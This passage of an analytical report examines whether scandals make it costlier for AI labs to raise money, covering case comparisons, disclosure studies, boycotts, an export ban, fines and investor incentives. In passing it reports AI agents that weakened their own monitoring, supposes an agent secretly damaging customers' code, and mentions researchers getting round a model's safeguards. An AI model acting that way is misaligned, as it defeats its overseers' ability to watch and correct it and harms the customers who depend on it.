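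Facebook later paid $5bn to settle with the Federal Trade Commission, about 1% of its value before the scandal. It also paid $100m to settle charges that it had misled investors by describing misuse of data as only a possibility when it knew misuse had happened. Unlike Cruise or Uber, Facebook made large profits and didn't have to sell shares while the price was low.

### Comparing the cases

The table adds Waymo and three AI labs for comparison.

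| Case | Permission to operate lost | Customers lost | Regulator or investors misled | Funders | Rivals able to take the business | Effect on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023–24 | Yes, in California | All, when service stopped | Yes, regulators | One main funder, GM | Yes, Waymo | Funding ended |
| Uber, 2017 | London licence refused, but service continued | Some | Yes, regulators | Many | Partly, Lyft | 30% discount on existing shares, none on new ones |
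| Facebook, 2018 | No | Few | Yes, investors | Needed no new money | Few | Shares recovered within two months |
| Waymo, 2025–26 | Partly, on California freeways | No sign | No finding | Mostly Alphabet | Few | $16bn raised before the freeway ban |
| xAI, Grok's images | Temporary bans in two countries | Possibly some advertisers | No finding | Several, many with ties to Musk | Yes | $20bn raised on terms agreed earlier |
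| OpenAI, agent incidents | No | No sign | Australia told months late | A few very large ones | Yes, Anthropic | Smaller round and lower price, mainly for financial reasons |
| Anthropic, Coxon's resignation | No | No sign | No finding | Many | Yes | $93.5bn raised |

Cruise stands out because it lost its permission to operate, depended on one funder and had a rival that could take its market. It might have survived any one of these problems. Waymo also depends on one main funder, but Alphabet is rich and Waymo leads its market. Uber had a capable rival, but it could keep earning money and turn to other investors.

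Whether a company misled people explains much less well which ones lost funding, because Cruise, Uber and Facebook all misled people and only Cruise lost its funding. Deception probably mattered at Cruise because it contributed to the suspension that followed an accident.

This pattern is only a hypothesis. Five yes-or-no features have 32 possible combinations, and many explanations can fit seven cases. This section also includes Cruise and Uber because investors withdrew or cut the price, and choosing cases by their outcome can make a common feature look like a cause. Suppose 100 companies have scandals, 60 of them mislead a regulator, and 10 lose their funding for unrelated reasons. About six of those ten will have misled a regulator, which can look like a pattern if one ignores the roughly 54 others that did the same and kept their funding.

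Argo AI lost its funding without a scandal. If it had happened to have an accident in 2022, it would probably be described in accounts like this one as a company destroyed by a scandal.

Companies in trouble also attract more scrutiny. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people to establish what Cruise's staff knew and when. Nobody has published a comparable investigation of Grok's images or of most other scandals that investors overlooked, so "no finding" in the table may only mean that nobody has investigated as thoroughly.

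## What would make reputational damage costly to an AI lab

Cruise lost its funding after a regulator took its cars off the road, while xAI and OpenAI kept raising money through their own scandals. Seven cases are too few to establish why, but there is other evidence on the likely reasons. A scandal could become expensive if someone can make the lab pay for the harm, customers leave, a government stops sales, fines are large for the company's size, or investors collectively refuse to fund the lab.

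### Harms that nobody can charge for

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether harm from AI shows up as a financial risk for the company responsible. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 American securities filings by 328 companies. A language model sorted both into 24 types of risk, such as privacy or disinformation, and a second model and a human checked samples of its work. An incident counted as disclosed if the company's filings warned of that type of risk, even in general terms. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event:

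| When the filings named the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Two incidents involving Alphabet in November 2024 illustrate the method. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet had already warned investors about that type of risk. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not disclose that type of risk before or after the changes.

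The study found that filings covered 67% of system failures and 2% of harms to society. It also found that companies never disclosed the risk behind 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, compared with 78% of those that harmed society as a whole.

Allmendinger and colleagues infer that companies mention a harm in their filings when someone can hold them to account for it. A person whose private data leaks can complain, claim compensation or cancel a subscription, but no particular person has a claim when disinformation spoils an election. Meta's face recognition, for example, was a harm people could claim compensation for. A court approved a $650m privacy settlement in Illinois, and Meta shut the feature down eight months later.

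Shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within a year tests whether companies simply warn about some risks more often than others, whatever happens to them. By chance, 29% of harms to society would have matched an earlier warning, compared with the actual 1%. The gap between system failures and harms to society also remained large among the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident.

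But the study measures disclosure, not cost. A company may leave out a risk because the risk costs it nothing, or because its lawyers would rather not mention it. Amazon had warned of the relevant risk in only 8 of 150 incidents, though some of its systems had injured workers. At a company of that size, even a real cost may be too small for investors to care about.

A warning is also weak evidence that a company is worried. *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38% of S&P 500 companies cite reputational risk from AI, more than cite any other AI risk, but cautions that companies often model these warnings on each other's.

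Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied what happened after AI incidents. Of the 6,893 press reports they could classify, more than three-quarters mentioned a restriction, a legal action, a financial response or a denial. That figure may overstate the consequences, because a denial costs almost nothing and the researchers did not check whether anyone carried out the responses.

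The disclosure study also leaves out private labs. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the JOBS Act, a 2012 American law. Companies previously had to report publicly once they had 500 registered shareholders. The law raised that threshold to 2,000, or 500 who don't meet a wealth or income test, and stopped counting employees paid in shares. An investment vehicle that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder. OpenAI could therefore grow to a valuation above $1tn without filing regular public reports. SpaceX and Anthropic now have to file them, so a later version of the study could include both.

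### Customers who leave

The best-measured customer revolt against an AI lab was over a military contract, not a safety scandal in the usual sense, but it gives an idea of how many people will switch when they disapprove of a lab.

On 27 February 2026 Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which it said had similar limits, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT.

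*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) used data from the research firm Sensor Tower to report that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before. ChatGPT's daily American users fell 13% that Saturday, but much of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip, since they were only 2% below the previous week's level. Website visits were down 17% from the previous week. Subscription revenue in the Claude app rose 28% on 27 February and another 25% the next day.

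According to *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), deletions peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March at about three times their normal level. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT has led every day since, though by less than before, and in May it reached a billion monthly users.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* called the boycott a rounding error for OpenAI, since 10 million weekly users are about 1% of ChatGPT's total. If one in ten of those users had paid $20 a month, losing them would have cost OpenAI $240m a year, or 0.5% of its annualised revenue of $50bn. The boycott also didn't stop the funding round that OpenAI had announced on 27 February, which grew from $110bn to $122bn by the time it closed in March, though some of the later investors may have committed earlier.

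ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, before any boycott, according to Fortune (2026). Later losses that were part of this trend could easily be mistaken for an effect of the Pentagon deal.

Grok's share rose from 1.6% to 15.2% over the same twelve months, a period that included its antisemitic posts and the first weeks in which it generated sexualised images. It may have lost some users over these incidents, but it gained many more.

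#### What business customers respond to

Businesses matter more to the labs' revenue than individual users do. Willison (2024) quoted a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, in which companies gave their reasons for changing AI models. Security and safety came first, at 46%, just ahead of price at 44% and performance at 42%. The survey combined security with safety, so the 46% may include companies that worry about leaked data but have no opinion about chatbots and suicide. An engineering director at Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, told VentureBeat that Anthropic prioritised "safety and security a lot more" than its rivals, but he was describing what makes a supplier attractive in his own industry.

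In a survey by the software company Dataiku, 55% of chief information officers had switched models at least once, and saving money was the main reason.

Businesses' spending is better evidence than their statements. Ramp, which manages companies' expenses, counts how many of its American customers pay each lab. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that OpenAI's adoption fell by 1.5% in February 2026, the largest monthly decline Ramp had recorded for any lab. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, wondered whether Anthropic had won customers by becoming fashionable after the Pentagon dispute. But the dispute came to a head on February 27, so it can explain very little of that month's decline.

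Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in April, when 34.4% of the businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. By October, those shares had grown to 44.8% and 40.6%, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). OpenAI gained business customers during the months when its agents were misbehaving. In October, when OpenAI described agents that had weakened their own monitoring, its customers' spending grew 2.1%, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic. The share of businesses paying SpaceX's AI unit, formerly xAI, rose from less than 2% in February to 6.3%.

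These businesses could have left easily. Ramp (2026) reports that 52% of its customers that pay OpenAI or Anthropic pay both. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey of individual users, found that they used 2.83 AI assistants on average. A customer that already pays both companies can move work from one to the other without cancelling anything, so a count of paying customers could miss the first signs of a boycott. The spending figures would reflect that shift, but they show no boycott either.

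Leaving may become harder. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, thinks switching costs are rising for large companies (a16z).

A scandal could still do serious damage if it worried the labs' biggest customers. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. The labs would lose 8% of that total if those businesses cut their spending by a tenth, but only 2% if the other 99% did. The biggest spenders are mostly venture-backed technology and finance companies, and engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp could classify by department. Grok's images would worry few of these customers in their work, but an agent that secretly damaged its customers' code would worry all of them at once.

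### Governments that stop sales

A government can remove a product from every customer at once, including those who don't care about the scandal. For example, on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone late that evening (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The ban also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, according to Fortune (2026).

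The government issued the order after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to a statement by Anthropic summarised in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety filter.

There is no published figure for the revenue Anthropic lost. It was probably small, because Fable 5 had gone on sale only three days before the order and customers could still use older models. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May was $47bn, or about $2.4bn over 19 days. If the two models would have brought in a fifth of that, and half of the affected customers used an older Claude model instead, the loss was about $245m, or 0.5% of a year's revenue.

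The interruption did not visibly hurt Anthropic's fundraising either. The company had raised $65bn in May, so it didn't need to sell shares in June. Its banks enlarged its credit line in September, and its IPO in November valued it at about $1.5tn. The ban was over by 1 July, so it is hard to blame for the slower growth that Mowshowitz found in the third quarter, unless it left customers wary of depending on Anthropic. The share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose by ten percentage points between April and October.

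In FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the ban barely moved the central forecast, an IPO in late 2026 at a valuation near $1.1tn, but made very bad outcomes more likely. If investors had seen a 5% chance that the ban would last and halve Anthropic's value, they should have valued the company 2.5% lower, a cut of about $24bn from $965bn. Most of that value would have returned when the department lifted the order. Anthropic actually listed about four weeks earlier than the forecast's middle estimate, and at a much higher valuation.

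A longer ban would have done more damage. In October, 69.5% of businesses' spending on AI models went to leading models such as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Astra and Sol. A lab that could sell only older models for a year would probably lose many customers to rivals they already pay.

#### Governments don't punish carelessness consistently

The government was hostile to Anthropic before anyone found the flaw in Fable 5. It had blacklisted the company in March, after the dispute over surveillance and weapons, and in June the Pentagon announced it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Another lab with the same flaw might have received a private warning. xAI, for instance, won a Pentagon contract a week after Grok's antisemitic posts.

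Anthropic thus lost government business because it was too restrictive, and later lost three weeks of sales because it was too permissive. Investors who price this kind of risk may be judging a lab's political relations more than its safety work. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the government's actions and attitude towards it could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

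SpaceX has the opposite exposure. Its shares fell after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Kharazian attributes the fall to Musk's ties with the Trump administration and thinks investors overreacted.

### Fines and the size of the company

European fines sound enormous because the law sets them as a percentage of worldwide revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% for practices it prohibits, and the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, allows up to 6%. But investors value the labs at many times their revenue. As a share of the company's value, a fine is

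fine ÷ value = percentage of revenue ÷ (value ÷ revenue)

The more optimistic investors are about a lab's future, the less a fine on its present revenue matters to them. A lab with $100bn of revenue and a valuation of $1.5tn is worth 15 times its revenue, so a fine of 7% of revenue costs it $7bn, or 0.47% of its value. The same fine would be 0.28% of value at OpenAI's 25 times revenue, and 0.1% at the roughly 70 times that investors paid for xAI. A retailer worth one year's revenue would lose 7% of its value.

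Repeated fines and lost growth can cost far more. The table uses the lab from the opening example, with $30bn of cash flow next year, 10% growth and a 12% required return. Its revenue next year is assumed to be $100bn.

| Event | Loss | Share of $1.5tn |
|---|---|---|
| No growth for one year, all of it recovered the year after | $2bn | 0.2% |
| One fine of 7% | $7bn | 0.5% |
| A $7bn fine every year for five years | $25bn | 1.7% |
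| No growth for one year, never recovered | $134bn | 8.9% |
| A fine of 7% of revenue every year, forever | $350bn | 23% |

The permanent fine lowers the lab's value so much because it is a share of revenue, and the lab keeps only $30bn of its $100bn revenue as cash. A $7bn fine takes almost a quarter of that cash. A regulator is unlikely to fine a company for the same thing forever, but a permanent safety rule would have the same effect if it required checks that cost 7% of revenue. The lab's value would again fall by 23%.

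A one-year pause in growth costs a lab $2bn if it catches up, because cash flow in the second year is $30bn instead of $33bn and then returns to its old path. It costs $134bn if the lab doesn't catch up, because cash flow in every later year is about 9% lower than it would have been. How customers behave after an interruption therefore matters more than the interruption itself. Anthropic's customers came back in July, but they had been without Fable 5 for less than three weeks.

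The result is also less sensitive to the valuation method than the earlier estimates of a higher required return, which varied enormously. If analysts value the lab at a multiple of its cash flow in ten years, a lost year of growth still lowers that cash flow by 9%.

A fine matters more to a lab that is short of cash. With OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50bn, a 7% fine would be $3.5bn, or about 23 days of its recent operating losses. Investors could easily cover that while they were willing to invest, but if they became reluctant, OpenAI would need the $3.5bn on top of money it was already struggling to raise.

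Companies also weigh a fine by the chance of getting one. If a regulator would impose the full $7bn in one case out of five, the expected cost is $1.4bn. A lab that cared only about money would keep a risky feature that earned more than that.

### Investors who refuse together

A single investor who refuses to buy a lab's shares has little effect if others are waiting to buy them. Orders for Anthropic's IPO came to almost seven times the shares on offer, so in theory the company could have lost 85% of the orders and still sold every share. The real threshold was lower, because some orders were inflated and a mass withdrawal would have frightened other buyers. Even so, a very large number of investors would have had to refuse on principle to affect the sale. The divestment formula also gives a small effect for listed companies, but a much larger one for a private lab with ten possible backers.

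Investors have made demands of AI companies and sometimes refused to invest, but the best-documented cases concerned OpenAI's corporate structure, SpaceX's accounts and, for xAI's debt, Musk's record as a borrower, rather than safety. Investors can also set conditions or refuse in private, so these cases don't show how common safety conditions are.

Shareholders of listed companies can act more openly by putting a proposal to a vote. In February 2024 a fund linked to American trade unions used one to ask Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it followed. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British investment manager Legal & General supported the proposal, and it won 37.5% of the vote, which is high for a proposal that management opposes. But the fund asked only for information, and investors who vote for a report usually keep their shares, so the company's cost of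 capital doesn't change.

Large investors also run a legal risk if they coordinate. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had broken antitrust law by jointly pressing coal companies to produce less. Funds that agreed to deny funding to a careless lab could expect the same accusation.

#### Fear of missing the winner

A fund that refuses to invest in a lab after a scandal gives up any profit, while the benefit of a safer lab goes to everyone. Suppose a fund can put $1bn into a young lab that has a 20% chance of growing tenfold and will otherwise fail. The investment is worth $2bn on average. If a scandal lowers the chance of success to 18%, it is still worth $1.8bn. The fund should refuse only if the scandal cuts the chance by more than half, to below 10%.

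This argument weakens as labs grow. A company worth $1.5tn would have to reach $15tn to repay investors tenfold. Suppose instead that it has a 60% chance of doubling in value and otherwise becomes worthless. A $1bn investment would then be worth $1.2bn on average. If the chance of success fell by a sixth, to 50%, the expected gain would disappear, which would be enough to put investors off. If this reasoning is right, investors may have overlooked scandals in 2025 and 2026 partly because the labs still had much room to grow, and investors could become less forgiving as the labs get larger.

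#### Backers who are also suppliers

Backers that sell to a lab have a reason to keep it growing after a scandal, but they may also report its safety problems. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest backers and suppliers, yet its researchers' report of a flaw in Fable 5 led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's best models. A supplier that offers a lab's models to its customers has its own reputation to protect, and it often understands the technology better than a pension fund does.

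Strauss and colleagues point out that if a disaster wiped out a lab, shareholders of the listed companies that invested in it would also bear some of the loss. An investor with stakes in several labs has another reason to care, because a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all of them. Such an investor could ask every lab to take the same precautions, so that none would fall behind the others. Mowshowitz says Anthropic takes a similar position on slowing down, in that it will let in outside evaluators on its own but wants the other measures to apply to the whole industry.

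#### Founders with the votes

At Uber, five investors with about 40% of the votes could force out the chief executive. Anthropic's shareholders could not easily do the same. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. The founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would take control only once enough founders had left. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, not a safety body.

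Investors who can't vote can still sell their shares, and a lower share price hurts founders and staff who own shares. But founders might respond to a scandal and the fall in price either by testing more carefully or by releasing products faster to win back investors. Founder control can also protect safety work, since founders who want to delay a model don't have to persuade a majority of shareholders.

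### The danger of punishing candour

OpenAI disclosed 19 incidents involving its agents and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. If investors lowered a lab's valuation every time it did something like this, other labs would learn to disclose nothing. A lab that discloses no incidents may have safer agents, or it may not be looking for problems.

Companies already reveal very little. Fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied became known through the company's own filings. Strauss and colleagues examined 7,856 AI-related filings in which publicly traded companies announced important events, and found them almost exclusively about business, such as licences and computing contracts.

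Whether it pays to hide a failure depends on the chance that outsiders will find it. Suppose disclosure costs a lab D. If it hides the failure, there is a chance q that someone discovers it, and the lab then loses H. Hiding costs less on average when

q × H < D

If disclosing a failure would cost a lab $10bn and a hidden failure has a 25% chance of being exposed, hiding it saves money on average unless exposure would cost more than $40bn. If outside evaluators raise the chance of exposure to 80%, that threshold falls to $12.5bn. Investors who want honesty should therefore react much more strongly to concealment than to the failure itself, and they should pay for independent checks. Cruise lost its permit partly because it left out the worst part of its accident when describing it.

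Investors could also reward openness more directly. A lab that reports a failure and fixes it reduces its future losses, so a valuation that falls on the news should partly recover as investors see that the fix works. This requires investors to know whether the lab has fixed the problem or only promised to, which they can seldom learn from a press release.

Mandatory reporting would reduce the problem, because a careful lab would no longer be at a disadvantage for disclosing incidents. Strauss and colleagues want listed companies to report important AI incidents within four business days, as they already must for cyberattacks. They argue that better disclosure would let investors reward well-managed companies with cheaper capital. There is some evidence from mining that disclosure changes behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators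 had to include their safety records in financial filings.

But the proposed rule would apply only to incidents that a reasonable investor would consider important, and each company would make that judgement first. A lab would have to report an agent that shut down its largest customer, but if nobody could make the lab pay for the harm, it could stay silent about an agent that spread large numbers of false stories during an election.
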